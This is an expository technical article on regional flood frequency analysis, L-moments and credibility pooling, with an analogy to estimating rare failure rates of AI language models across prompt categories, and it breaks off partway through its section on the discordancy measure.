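# Pooling sparse records of extreme events: regional flood frequency analysis, actuarial credibility, and failure data across prompt categories

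## Why rare-event estimates borrow data from elsewhere

Regional flood frequency analysis and actuarial credibility are long-established ways of estimating rare or uncertain losses when there are few directly relevant data. Hydrologists use regional analysis to size dams, bridges and flood defences. They combine the flood records of many rivers to estimate an extreme flood on one of them. Insurers use credibility to set premiums, weighting the claims of one group of policyholders (a risk class) against the claims of the whole portfolio. People who test AI language models face a similar shortage of data. They sort test prompts into categories by topic, task or source, count the failures in each category, and often see too few to estimate a rate. Below, a record is the set of observations from one river site, risk class or prompt category, and a pool is the set of records combined to estimate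 something about one of them.

A 100-year flood is a level that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year. The reference article *100-year flood* gives the chance that n years include at least one T-year flood as 1 − (1 − 1/T)^n. For a 100-year flood and a 30-year record, this is 26%, so about three in four gauges with 30 years of data have never recorded a 100-year flood. The remaining records are hardly more useful, since a flood that appears once in 30 years looks like a 30-year flood.

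Suppose a tester runs 2,000 independent prompts through a model and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^2000. Setting that to 5% gives an upper 95% bound on p of about 0.15%, or 1,500 failures in a million prompts. A shortcut is the "rule of three", which approximates the bound as 3/n, where n is the number of trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report complication rates of zero in series of more than 30 patients. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. By the same formula, a hydrologist who wanted a 95% chance of catching at least one 100-year flood would need about 300 years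 of data.

The bound depends on what the tester pools. If the tester divides the 2,000 prompts into ten categories of 200, each category alone has a bound of 1.5%. Averaging those ten bounds gives 1.5% for the whole mix, though the 2,000 prompts together support 0.15%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes how pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such bounds. But the 0.15% bound applies only to the mix. If one category failed at 1.5% and the other nine never failed, the mix would fail at 0.15%, and the test would still record no failures about one time in twenty. To claim 0.15% for each category, the tester has to assume that all ten fail at the same rate.

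*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against keeping loose bounds for the sake of caution, because a deliberately high bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later prediction or decision. It recommends using whatever outside information exists. Pooling is a disciplined way to do this. In hydrology, Voit, Fauer and Heistermann (2026) still name short records as a common limit, especially for flash floods in small basins. In *Considering rainfall events from a neighborhood improves local flood frequency analysis*, they extend these records with simulated floods from storms that fell on similar catchments nearby.

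### Return period, tail and tail shape

The return period of a level is the average time between events that exceed it, so a level with a return period of T years has a 1/T chance of being exceeded in any given year. Two 100-year floods can occur in successive years, which is why hydrologists often prefer to quote the annual probability. The flow that corresponds to a given return period is called a flood quantile. In an example from *Floods*, a public guide from the US Geological Survey, a river's 50-year quantile is 10,000 cubic feet per second and its 100-year quantile is 15,000. According to the guide, the calculation requires at least ten years of data, and the 100-year level will change as new data arrive, especially after a huge flood.

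The tail of a distribution is the stretch beyond the values that turn up in ordinary years. Tail shape is the parameter that governs how fast the probability of ever larger events falls. To extrapolate into the tail, hydrologists commonly fit the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution to the largest flow of each year. Theory offers some support for the choice, because the GEV is the only possible limit for suitably rescaled maxima of many independent draws from one distribution. It has three parameters. Location places the curve on the flow axis, scale stretches it, and shape bends its upper end. The T-year quantile is

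location + (scale / shape) × {1 − [−ln(1 − 1/T)]^shape}.

In this form, which Ganora and Laio (2016), in *A comparison of regional flood frequency analysis approaches in a simulation framework*, use, a negative shape means a heavy tail, in which very large floods remain fairly likely. A positive shape puts a ceiling on the possible flood. At zero the formula turns into its limit, the Gumbel distribution. (Much of the statistical literature reverses the sign, a regular source of error when people carry numbers from one paper to another.)

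With location 1 and scale 0.5, the formula gives these floods:

| Return period (years) | Shape +0.1 | Shape 0 | Shape −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| 20 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 3.40 |
| 100 | 2.84 | 3.30 | 5.96 |
| 1,000 | 3.49 | 4.45 | 12.57 |

The three rivers are almost indistinguishable in a typical year, but the heavy-tailed river's 1,000-year flood is nearly three times that of the river with shape zero. Most years in any record therefore carry little information about shape, and a short record is likely to lack the few large floods that do. This is the main reason hydrologists use other rivers to estimate the shape but use the site's own record to estimate the typical flood.

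### What a pool gains and what it costs

An estimate can go wrong by chance, because the record happened to include a wet decade, or systematically, because the method aims at the wrong value. Statisticians call the first variance and the second bias, and for any estimator

mean squared error = variance + bias².

Pooling lowers the variance of an estimate by using more data. It also adds bias if the records differ in the quantity the analyst wants to estimate.

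Suppose the 100-year floods of two rivers are each expressed as a multiple of the river's typical annual flood. Each record alone gives an unbiased estimate of this multiple with a standard error of 0.6, and so a mean squared error of 0.36. If the two estimates are independent, their average has a variance of 0.18. If the true multiples are 2.9 and 3.1, the average has an expected value of 3.0, which is off by 0.1 for either river. Its mean squared error is 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19, about half that of a single record. If the true multiples are instead 2.2 and 3.8, the bias grows to 0.8 and the mean squared error is 0.18 + 0.64 = 0.82, more than double that of a single record. For the second river, the pooled estimate is also dangerously low on average, so engineers there will tend to build too low.

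Pooling two records reduces the mean squared error only if their true values differ by less than 1.41 standard errors, which is 0.85 here. This threshold falls as records get longer, because more data reduce the variance but not the bias that pooling introduces. For two rivers that differ by 0.6, pooling lowers the error from 0.36 to 0.27 in this example. With records four times as long, the standard error falls to roughly 0.3, and pooling the same two rivers raises the error from 0.09 to 0.135.

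Ganora and Laio's simulations show the same pattern at a realistic size. They placed eleven virtual gauges along a line, drew independent annual floods for each from a GEV with known parameters, and estimated the 200-year flood as a multiple of the site's mean annual flood. Their methods included a fit to each site's own record and a single curve for all eleven sites. The figures below are average relative errors over 500 simulations. In the "mild" case, the GEV shape parameter is −0.2 along one half of the line and 0 along the other. In the "strong" case, it is −0.3 and +0.1.

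| Differences between sites | Years per record | Own record only | One curve for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.167 | 0.052 |
| Mild | 20 | 0.263 | 0.180 |
| Mild | 50 | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| Mild | 100 | 0.123 | 0.179 |
| Strong | 50 | 0.180 | 0.358 |

Pooling cuts the error by more than two thirds when the sites are identical but doubles it when they differ strongly. In the latter case the true multiples are about 5.0 and 2.5 on the two halves of the line, so a single curve has to miss at least one of them badly. When the sites differ mildly, the error of the pooled curve stays at 18% however long the records are, while the error of the single record keeps falling. Pooling therefore helps at 20 years, makes little difference at 50 and increases the error at 100. These simulations treat the sites as independent, but real neighbouring rivers flood in the same storms, so a real pool holds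 less information than the same number of years from independent sites.

Lettenmaier, Wallis and Wood (1987), in *Effect of regional heterogeneity on flood frequency estimation*, found that pooled GEV estimates tolerate modest differences between sites in relative spread, and tolerate differences in skewness rather well. Das and Cunnane (2011), in *Examination of homogeneity of selected Irish pooling groups*, used a careful rule to build a pool for each of 85 Irish gauges, then checked whether the members' relative spread (the L-CV, a summary less sensitive to outliers than the usual one) stayed within the 95% limits expected from chance. Every member passed in only one pool. A perfectly uniform pool of a dozen sites would have at least one member outside the limits about half the time, so one or two are little evidence of real differences. But 44 of the 85 pools had three or more, which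 chance would produce in about 2% of uniform pools of that size. Hydrologists mostly work with pools whose members differ somewhat, and have to ask whether the differences matter at the length of record they have.

### No pooling, full pooling and partial pooling

No pooling means fitting each record separately. Full pooling, or complete pooling, treats all the data as if they came from a single source. Partial pooling gives each record an estimate between its own value and the pool's. *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) describes partial pooling as a compromise, because separate analyses neglect the information in the other groups and an aggregate analysis does not distinguish variation within groups from variation between them. Statisticians also call this shrinkage, because the individual estimates move toward a common centre.

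For the two rivers above, a compromise between no pooling and full pooling does well in both cases, provided that the weights are right. When the true multiples are 2.2 and 3.8, the best mixture puts a weight of 0.78 on the river's own estimate and 0.22 on the average of the two. Its mean squared error is 0.32, compared with 0.36 for no pooling and 0.82 for full pooling. When the true multiples are 2.9 and 3.1, the best weight on the river's own estimate drops to 0.05, and the result barely differs from full pooling. These weights depend on the true difference between the rivers, which nobody knows. Equal weights would give the dissimilar pair an error of 0.385, which is worse than not pooling.

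With many records the analyst can estimate how much the true values vary across the pool and set the weight from that. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) works out the mean squared error of such an estimate, with weight w on the record's own average:

w² × (chance variance of that average) + (1 − w)² × (variance of the true means between records).

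At the best w, this is always smaller than the chance variance alone, so partial pooling beats no pooling. The guarantee is an average over the pool, and it assumes that the analyst knows the pool's mean and both variances. An individual record can still come out worse. In the classic demonstration, *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris shrank the batting averages of 18 baseball players over their first 45 at-bats toward a common mean and predicted the rest of the season more accurately overall, but shrinkage makes the estimate worse for a truly exceptional player. This is a problem for anyone looking for the one prompt category in which a model fails unusually often, because shrinkage can hide how unusual that category is.

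Researchers have already applied partial pooling to AI evaluation. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) includes an estimator that shrinks a model's measured performance on each subgroup toward the common mean. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published *HiBayES* (2025), a general framework for fitting partial-pooling models to evaluation results. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that these models gave the most stable estimates on a benchmark of agent tasks, and that evaluators seldom use them.

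These applications mostly concern ordinary success rates, and their weights may not suit rare failures. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) predicts a system's success rate as (2m + s)/(2 + n), where m is the rate that public results suggest and s is the number of successes in n observed outcomes. Outside knowledge therefore counts for only two observations, which is sensible when n is small and the rate is not close to 0 or 1. If the same formula is used for failures, with m at 0.1% and no failures in 2,000 prompts, the estimated failure rate is one in a million. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would produce no failures in 2,000 prompts about 14% of the time.

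An analyst can also pool only some features of a distribution, as the index-flood method does. It divides each river's floods by that river's typical annual flood, fully pools the rescaled data to estimate the shape of a single curve, and multiplies that curve by the site's own typical flood to set the scale. Norway's guidelines worked this way when Thorarinsdottir, Hellton and colleagues (2018) proposed a replacement in *Bayesian regional flood frequency*. The guidelines gave each region one curve, the average over its sites, and did not account for the uncertainty in that curve.

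Credibility methods estimate a mean by partial pooling. In *Experience Rating and Credibility*, Bühlmann (1967) asked whether actuaries could do without the classical assumption that all the risks in a class are alike and share one proper rate. The resulting formula gives each class's own average a weight between 0 and 1 and gives the remaining weight to the portfolio's average.

### River sites, risk classes and prompt categories

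The table compares the three kinds of record. The third column is a proposal to test against the precedents, not an established equivalence.

| | River site | Risk class | Prompt category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observation | Largest flow in a year | Claims in a policy year | Failure or no failure on a prompt |
| Quantity wanted | Flood of a long return period | Expected claims next year | Failure rate, or the worst prompt among very many |
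| Taken from the pool | Shape of the curve, fully | Mean, in part | Open |
| Kept from the record | Typical flood | Mean, in part | Open |
| Grounds for pooling | Similar climate and catchment | Similar insured risks | Similar topic, task or source |

A river record gives a magnitude every year, so even a decade without major floods helps estimate the flood frequency curve, but a prompt that doesn't elicit the unwanted behaviour is recorded only as a zero, and a set of zeros has no tail shape to pool. Jones and colleagues address this by estimating the probability that each prompt elicits the behaviour, which replaces a yes-or-no outcome with a quantity whose distribution has a tail.

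## Fitting one flood curve to many rivers

The index-flood method scales one shared curve by each river's typical annual flood, its index flood. The shared curve, called the growth curve, gives the flood of each return period as a multiple of the index flood. *Flood-frequency analyses, Manual of Hydrology* (Dalrymple, 1960) set out the version that the US Geological Survey used. It required two graphs for a region, the growth curve and a plot of mean annual flood against drainage area. To estimate flood frequencies at a point on a stream, even one without a gauge, an engineer measured the drainage area from a map, read the mean annual flood off the plot, and multiplied it by the growth-curve ratios for return periods of 2, 10, 25 and 50 years.

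Later hydrologists kept this structure but changed the statistical methods. Britain's Flood Studies Report of 1975 divided the British Isles into eleven regions and gave each a single growth curve. In the early 1980s Wallis fitted the curve by averaging summary statistics from the separate sites, which is still the usual method. *Some statistics useful in regional frequency analysis* (Hosking and Wallis, 1993) added numerical checks on the choice of sites and distribution. *Regional Frequency Analysis* (Hosking and Wallis, 1997) gives the complete procedure.

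### What the method assumes

Let F be the probability that a year's largest flow stays at or below some level, so that the 100-year flood has F = 0.99. Let Q_i(F) be that level at site i. The method assumes that

Q_i(F) = m_i q(F),

where m_i is the index flood of site i and q is the common growth curve. Only m_i varies from river to river. If one river's index flood is twice another's, its 10-year flood is also twice as large, and so is its 1,000-year flood.

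*A Regional Bayesian POT Model for Flood Frequency Analysis* (Ribatet, Sauquet and colleagues, 2008) shows that multiplying floods that follow a GEV distribution by a constant multiplies the location and scale parameters by that constant and leaves the shape parameter unchanged. The rivers in a pool, which are assumed to differ only by such a constant, therefore all have the same tail shape and the same spread relative to their mean. The model cannot represent a river whose rare floods are disproportionately large compared with its ordinary ones.

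Hydrologists have long objected to this assumption. In 1962 Benson pointed out that in US data the relative spread of annual floods tends to fall as catchment size increases, and Ribatet and colleagues cite later work that finds constant relative spread neither confirmed in practice nor justified physically. Hosking and Wallis accept that the assumption never holds exactly. They argue that the method tolerates moderate departures, and that careful selection of sites (the subject of the next section) can keep them moderate.

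The procedure also assumes that the floods at each site come from one unchanging distribution and that successive years are independent. Both assumptions are plausible for annual maxima, as long as nobody has dammed the river or transformed the land around it. It further assumes that different sites flood independently, although neighbouring rivers do not, and that the analyst has chosen the right mathematical form for q.

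### L-moments

To fit the growth curve, the analyst must summarise the spread and asymmetry of each record. The traditional summaries are the standard deviation and the skewness, which use the squares and cubes of deviations from the mean. In a short record, cubing gives most of the weight to the largest flood. L-moments use differences between ordered observations, without squaring or cubing them.

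Draw n floods at random from a distribution, sort them, and let X(j:n) be the j-th smallest. The first three L-moments are the expected values

λ1 = E[X(1:1)]

λ2 = ½ E[X(2:2) − X(1:2)]

λ3 = ⅓ E[X(3:3) − 2X(2:3) + X(1:3)].

The first L-moment, λ1, is the mean. The second, λ2, is half the expected gap between two randomly chosen floods, so it measures spread. The bracket in λ3 is the gap between the largest and middle of three floods, minus the gap between the middle and smallest. Its average is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when high floods stretch further above the middle than low ones fall below it.

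Dividing these quantities by one another removes the units:

L-CV = λ2/λ1 and L-skewness = λ3/λ2.

L-CV lies between 0 and 1 for flows, which cannot be negative. In moderately skewed data it is often about half the ordinary coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). L-skewness lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 for the normal distribution, 0.17 for the Gumbel and 0.33 for the exponential.

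Suppose a record holds five annual floods of 60, 80, 100, 140 and 220 cubic metres per second. The mean is 120. The average gap across the ten possible pairs is 76, and half of that, 38, is the estimate of λ2. The bracket in λ3 averages 42 across the ten possible sets of three, and a third of that, 14, is the estimate of λ3. The L-CV is then 38/120 = 0.32 and the L-skewness is 14/38 = 0.37. Both ratios would stay the same if every flood were ten times as large.

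Listing pairs and triples is slow for a real record, so software uses weighted sums that give the same answers. If x_j is the j-th smallest of n floods, let b0 be the mean, b1 the average of x_j(j − 1)/(n − 1), and b2 the average of x_j(j − 1)(j − 2)/[(n − 1)(n − 2)]. The estimate of λ2 is 2b1 − b0, and the estimate of λ3 is 6b2 − 6b1 + b0. For the five floods above, b1 is 79 and b2 is 61.33.

Hydrologists prefer these ratios because ordinary skewness can be badly biased in short records. The skewness of a sample of n observations cannot exceed the square root of n, whatever the distribution. Hosking and Wallis give the example of a lognormal distribution with a true skewness of 6.91. A 20-year record from it can have a skewness of at most 4.47, so every such record understates the asymmetry by at least a third. Sample L-skewness has no comparable ceiling, and its bias is small even at 20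 observations, except for some strongly skewed distributions.

L-moments are also less sensitive than ordinary moments to a single extreme value. Among 34 annual maximum wind speeds at Corpus Christi, Texas, the highest is 128 miles per hour and the next is 77. When Hosking and Wallis deleted the highest value, the ordinary skewness fell 61%, from 3.37 to 1.32, while the L-skewness fell 27%, from 0.51 to 0.37. They also drew random subsets from 77 years of floods on the Oconto River in Wisconsin. The ordinary skewness of a subset was close to one of two values, depending on whether the subset included the largest flood. The L-skewness varied a good deal in small subsets but stayed centred on its value for the full record.

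A heavy-tailed GEV distribution has infinite ordinary skewness when its shape parameter is −1/3 or lower, and a skewness calculated from a record then does not estimate anything. L-moments still exist as long as the mean does. At a shape of −1/3 the L-skewness is only 0.40, a value that flood and wind records often reach.

L-skewness is still imprecise when estimated from a single short record. For six stations in the south-eastern United States with 19 to 35 years of wind data, Hosking and Wallis obtained L-skewness values from 0.04 to 0.51 and GEV shape parameters from +0.21 to −0.47. Some of that range may reflect real differences in climate, but much of it could be chance. The index-flood method reduces the chance variation by averaging over sites.

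### From the records to a growth curve

The analyst first divides each site's annual floods by that site's index flood. L-CV and L-skewness do not depend on scale, so software can skip the division and calculate them from the original flows.

The station-year method, which hydrologists once used, puts all the rescaled floods into one large sample and fits a curve to it. But each index flood is an estimate, and a 15-year record gives a worse estimate than a 60-year record. Rescaled floods from different sites therefore do not follow quite the same distribution, even when the true growth curves are identical. Another option is to estimate every index flood and the shared curve together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed floods most probable. Hosking and Wallis prefer averaging the ratios because it is simpler and the averages are a useful summary of the pool,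 but they claim no theoretical advantage over maximum likelihood.

The average can weight sites by record length or equally. If all the sites share one growth curve, the variance of a site's ratio is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of years, and weighting by n gives the most precise average. If the sites differ, a river with a long record and an untypical distribution can distort the average, and weighting by n increases the distortion. Das and Cunnane chose equal weights for their Irish pools for this reason. *Regional Frequency Analysis using L-Moments*, Hosking's software package for the method, weights by record length by default and offers equal weights as an option. An analyst who is unsure can calculate both, and a large gap between the results is a reason to look more closely at the longest records.

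The next step is to find the distribution whose L-CV and L-skewness equal the two averages. For a GEV growth curve with the median as index flood, Das and Cunnane write the T-year factor as

X_T = 1 + (β/k) × {(ln 2)^k − [ln(T/(T − 1))]^k}.

Here k is the shape parameter, with the same sign convention as before (negative for a heavy tail), and β is the scale parameter divided by the median. At T = 2 the two terms in the braces cancel and the factor is 1, as it should be, because the median is the two-year flood. Writing t2 for the pooled L-CV and t3 for the pooled L-skewness, the parameters are

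c = 2/(3 + t3) − ln 2/ln 3

k = 7.8590c + 2.9554c²

β = k t2 / {t2[Γ(1 + k) − (ln 2)^k] + Γ(1 + k)(1 − 2^(−k))},

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula for k is an approximation, accurate to within 0.001 for L-skewness between −0.5 and 0.5. L-skewness alone determines k, and so the tail shape. L-CV affects only β, which stretches the curve.

Finally, the analyst multiplies X_T by each site's own index flood to get that site's T-year flood.

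### Five rivers worked through

The five rivers below are invented. Their records total 200 years.

| River | Years | Median flood (m³/s) | L-CV | L-skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| B | 30 | 150 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| C | 40 | 85 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| D | 50 | 320 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| E | 60 | 210 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

With equal weights, the pooled L-CV is 1.25/5 = 0.25 and the pooled L-skewness is 1.00/5 = 0.20. Then

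c = 2/3.20 − 0.63093 = −0.00593

k = 7.8590 × (−0.00593) + 2.9554 × (−0.00593)² = −0.0465.

For β, the ingredients are Γ(0.9535) = 1.0291, (ln 2)^k = 1.0172 and 2^(−k) = 1.0328. The numerator is −0.0465 × 0.25 = −0.01162. The denominator is 0.25 × (1.0291 − 1.0172) + 1.0291 × (1 − 1.0328) = −0.03074. Their ratio gives β = 0.378. (When k is close to zero both numbers are tiny, so it is best to carry more decimals than appear here.)

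For the 100-year flood, ln(100/99) is 0.01005, which raised to the power k gives 1.2385. The factor is

X_100 = 1 + (0.378/−0.0465) × (1.0172 − 1.2385) = 2.80.

For every river in the pool, the 100-year flood is thus 2.80 times the median flood. The next table compares this with the results of fitting a GEV to each record separately, using the same formulas.

| River | 100-year factor, own record | 100-year flood, own record (m³/s) | 100-year flood, pooled (m³/s) |
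|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.33 | 173 | 112 |
| B | 2.14 | 321 | 420 |
| C | 3.19 | 271 | 238 |
| D | 2.63 | 841 | 896 |
| E | 2.29 | 482 | 588 |

Pooling changes the estimates from the two shortest records most, lowering river A's by 35% and raising river B's by 31%. If the rivers share a growth curve, these changes remove noise. But if river A has a heavier tail than the others, its pooled estimate is too low, and 20 years of data isn't enough to tell which is true. The index-flood method uses the pooled estimate outright. A later section describes methods that also give some weight to the site's own shape.

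Weighting by record length instead lowers the pooled L-CV to 0.241 and the pooled L-skewness to 0.186, because the longest records happen to have low ratios. The 100-year factor falls 5%, from 2.80 to 2.66.

An error in L-skewness matters more. If the pooled L-CV is still 0.25 but the pooled L-skewness is 0.30, the same steps give c = −0.0249, k = −0.194 and β = 0.333, and the 100-year factor rises to 3.35.

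| Return period (years) | Factor at L-skewness 0.20 | Factor at L-skewness 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.76 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 3.35 |
| 1,000 | 3.94 | 5.71 |

The 10-year flood hardly changes, but the 100-year flood increases by 20% and the 1,000-year flood by 45%. An error this large is possible in such a small pool. The five L-skewness values have a standard deviation of 0.095, so their average has a standard error of about 0.043. A 95% interval for the average (with four degrees of freedom) runs from about 0.08 to 0.32, and correlation between the rivers would widen it. Das and Cunnane required at least 500 years of data in each pool, two and a half times as many as this pool has.

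A growth curve also has to be used with the index flood it was fitted for. In this example the mean of the fitted distribution is about 1.10 times its median, so the 100-year flood is 2.80 times the median but only 2.55 times the mean. Multiplying the river's mean flood by 2.80 would overestimate the 100-year flood by about 10%. Hosking and Wallis use the mean. The median is less sensitive to one exceptional year, which helps when the index flood comes from a short record.

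### Growth curves from real rivers

Hosking and Wallis divided 104 gauging stations in Appalachia into seven groups and fitted a GEV growth curve to each, with the mean as index flood. The 10-year factors range from 1.80 to 1.99, the 100-year factors from 3.85 to 6.15, and the 1,000-year factors from 7.34 to 17.04. Assigning a river to the wrong group would therefore change the estimate of its 10-year flood only slightly, but could more than double the estimate of its 1,000-year flood or cut it by more than half.

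Two neighbouring rivers from one of these groups show the effect of the shared curve. The gauges on Little Falls at Blue Mount and on Western Run, both in Maryland, are seven miles apart, have drainage areas of 53 and 60 square miles, and have records from 1945 to 1991. Their annual floods were broadly similar except in 1972, when Hurricane Agnes produced a peak of 8,280 cubic feet per second at Blue Mount and 38,000 on Western Run. The estimates below are in cubic feet per second.

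| | Blue Mount | Western Run |
|---|---|---|
| 100-year flood, own record | 9,110 | 22,990 |
| 100-year flood, pooled | 15,000 | 19,300 |
| 1,000-year flood, own record | 16,000 | 78,000 |
| 1,000-year flood, pooled | 42,800 | 55,100 |

When the two records are fitted separately, the estimated 1,000-year floods differ by a factor of 4.9. Under the pooled curve they differ by a factor of 1.29, which is the ratio of the two mean floods and is the same at every return period. The pooled estimate for Blue Mount is much higher than one based on its own record alone. In effect, the method treats the 1972 flood on Western Run as one that could equally have happened at Blue Mount.

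Whether that is right depends on why the rivers responded so differently. Separate fits are appropriate if some lasting feature of the Western Run basin makes it produce larger floods in big storms, but the pooled estimates are better if the heaviest rain just happened to fall there. Hosking and Wallis favour the second explanation, arguing that physical differences between such similar basins can rarely account for so large a gap. This is a judgement about hydrology that one storm cannot test.

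### Rivers without a gauge

An ungauged river has no floods from which to calculate a mean or median. The analyst assigns it to a pool on the basis of features such as altitude and rainfall, takes the growth curve from that pool, and estimates the index flood by regression on catchment features. This regression is the modern form of Dalrymple's plot against drainage area. A common version is

index flood = a × (drainage area)^b,

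which becomes a straight line when both sides are in logarithms. For one river in a group of 14 French stations, Ribatet and colleagues fitted a = 0.12 and b = 1.01 without using that river's own floods, with area in square kilometres. The river drains 54.5 square kilometres, so the formula predicts an index flood of about 6.8 cubic metres per second. Area explained 94% of the variance in the fit.

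An error in the predicted index flood causes the same percentage error in the flood estimate at every return period, even if the growth curve is accurate. If the regression predicts an index flood 25% too high, every flood estimate will also be 25% too high.

The size of this error is easy to misjudge, because the regression is fitted to estimated index floods. Hosking and Wallis write the model, for a single catchment feature, as

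observed mean at site i = θ0 + θ1 log(area_i) + u_i + e_i.

The term u_i is the amount by which the true mean flood differs from the formula's value, and e_i is the sampling error of the observed mean, with variance σ_i²/n_i for a site with standard deviation σ_i and n_i years of data. For a river whose standard deviation is half its mean, a 20-year record gives a sampling error of about 11% of the mean (0.5/√20). Ordinary least squares combines the two errors, so the scatter around the fitted line overstates the formula's error. Stedinger and Tasker's generalised least squares, which Hosking and Wallis recommend, estimates the variance of u_i separately, gives short records less weight, and accounts for neighbouring rivers having wet years at the same time.

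Even choosing a formula is difficult when there are few gauges. Crochet (2015), in *Regional Flood Frequency Analysis*, studied twelve Icelandic rivers fed partly by glaciers and groundwater. Twelve rivers were too few for a regression on several features at once, so he combined features such as area, precipitation and altitude into twelve single variables. He tried each variable in a power law and in a straight-line formula, which gave 24 candidates. He then treated each river in turn as ungauged, predicted its index flood from the others in its pool, and compared the prediction with the river's actual record. For most rivers, at least one formula came close to the observed index flood, but it was not always the same one. An ungauged river has no record to test the formulas against, so Crochet selects one by how well it performed across the gauged rivers.

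## Choosing which rivers to pool and testing the choice

The index-flood method gives every river in a pool the same growth curve, so a river's estimated 1,000-year flood depends heavily on which other rivers are in the pool. Hydrologists usually choose the rivers by catchment features such as area and rainfall, then use the flood records to check whether they look similar.

### Maps, clusters and regions of influence

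The simplest pools are regions on a map, like the eleven in Britain's 1975 report. But neighbouring catchments can differ in size, soil and lake storage, and flood estimates jump at a regional boundary even where the rivers hardly change.

Cluster analysis groups rivers by their features instead. In *Statistical Regionalization for Estimation of Extreme River Discharges*, Asadi, Engelke and Davison (2016) call Ward's method the most common technique. The method starts with each river as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total variance within clusters, until it reaches the number of clusters the analyst wants.

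Hosking and Wallis formed their seven Appalachian groups this way. According to the worked example in Hosking's software manual, they used the logarithm of drainage area, the square root of gauge elevation, latitude and longitude. They divided each by its standard deviation and tripled the area term, so that area counted nine times as much in squared distance. A second algorithm, K-means, then moved individual gauges to the cluster with the nearest centre. The analysts chose the factor of three and the number of clusters themselves.

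Clusters have boundaries too. A river near the edge of one cluster may resemble rivers in the next cluster more than those on the far side of its own. In 1990 Burn proposed building a separate pool around each target site, its region of influence. The analyst calculates the distance from target i to every gauged site j,

d_ij = √[Σ_k W_k (X_ki − X_kj)²],

where X_ki is the k-th catchment feature of site i and W_k is the weight of that feature, and admits the nearest sites until the pool is large enough. Two similar rivers then have pools that largely overlap, and each river sits near the middle of its own pool unless its features are extreme. Simulations by Ganora and Laio support the move away from hard boundaries, since a spatially smooth method did better than its rivals in a wide range of conditions.

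Das and Cunnane formed their Irish pools using the logarithm of area, the logarithm of average annual rainfall, and the baseflow index (roughly, the share of a river's flow that comes from groundwater and other slow sources). They divided each by its standard deviation and gave them weights of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1. A site that differs from the target by one standard deviation in log area alone is therefore at a distance of √1.5 ≈ 1.22, compared with √0.1 ≈ 0.32 for the same difference in baseflow index alone.

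Viglione's *Non-Supervised Regional Frequency Analysis* describes one way to choose the features, which is to regress the L-CV of the gauged sites on different combinations of features and keep those with a strong relationship. Das and Cunnane found no strong relationship in Ireland. Their best model, drawn from a list of 25 features, used stream length, a wetness index and the extent of drainage works, and explained 29% of the variance in L-CV. Four features from British practice explained 21%. Some of the unexplained variance is sampling noise in the L-CVs, but a pool chosen using these features could still easily include dissimilar rivers.

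The combination of features hardly mattered either. Das and Cunnane simulated flood records 10,000 times for each of eight combinations and compared the average error of the 100-year growth factor. The error was 15.11% with area and rainfall, 15.13% with area alone, 15.57% with all four British features, and 16.21% with the worst pair. They kept the baseflow index anyway, because engineers may want the pool to reflect how a catchment responds to rain.

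### How many years a pool needs

The Flood Estimation Handbook, the British manual of 1999, recommends that a pool for estimating the T-year flood hold at least 5T station-years, the total years of data across its records. For a 100-year flood, this 5T rule means pooling at least 500 station-years, or about 14 Irish stations, whose records average 36.5 years.

Das and Cunnane explain that the rule is a compromise between pooling too few sites, which makes the estimate imprecise, and pooling too many, which brings in rivers that differ from the target. Hosking and Wallis preferred slightly too many, because the method tolerates small differences, but they saw little gain beyond about 20 sites. The 5T rule already exceeds that number for a 200-year flood, which would need about 27 Irish stations. A 1,000-year flood would need 5,000 station-years of data, but all 85 stations in the Irish study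 together supplied only 3,213 annual floods.

Applied literally, the rule also gives a river a different pool for each return period, so its 50-year and 200-year estimates may not lie on the same curve. A fixed pool size avoids this. Kjeldsen and Jones reported in 2009 that pools of 500 station-years performed well across a range of return periods.

### Why not to choose sites by their floods

The Handbook advises against choosing rivers to pool by the similarity of their L-CVs, even though the method assumes that the L-CVs are equal. Sites with similar flood statistics may just have had similar floods in recent history, and the approach is useless for an ungauged river. Asadi and colleagues also cite Castellarin, Burn and Brath's objection that an analyst who both selects and tests a pool using flood statistics is using the same information twice.

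Suppose 60 rivers share one Gumbel growth curve with an L-CV of 0.20, and each has an independent 30-year record. Chance alone gives the sample L-CVs a standard deviation of about 0.027. If the analyst sorts the rivers by sample L-CV into three groups of 20, the groups will average roughly 0.17, 0.20 and 0.23. Their 100-year floods will appear to be 1.99, 2.16 and 2.33 times the mean flood, although the true factor is 2.16 for all 60 rivers. The sample L-CVs within each group will also vary less than those of 20 rivers picked at random from the 60, because the sorting has removed much of the chance variation. All three groups will therefore pass a homogeneity test, even though the first underestimates the 100-year flood and the third overestimates it.

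Choosing rivers by their catchment features leaves the flood records available to test the choice. Hosking and Wallis supplied two statistics for this test, one to find unusual sites and one to measure how much the whole pool varies.

### The discordancy measure D

D measures how far one site's L-moment ratios lie from those of the rest of the pool. For each site i, let u_i be the vector of its L-CV, L-skewness and L-kurtosis. (L-kurtosis is the next ratio in the series and measures how much of the distribution's spread lies in its tails.) If ū is the average vector over the N sites, then

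A = Σ_j (u_j − ū)(u_j − ū)ᵀ

D_i = (N/3)(u_i − ū)ᵀ A⁻¹ (u_i − ū).

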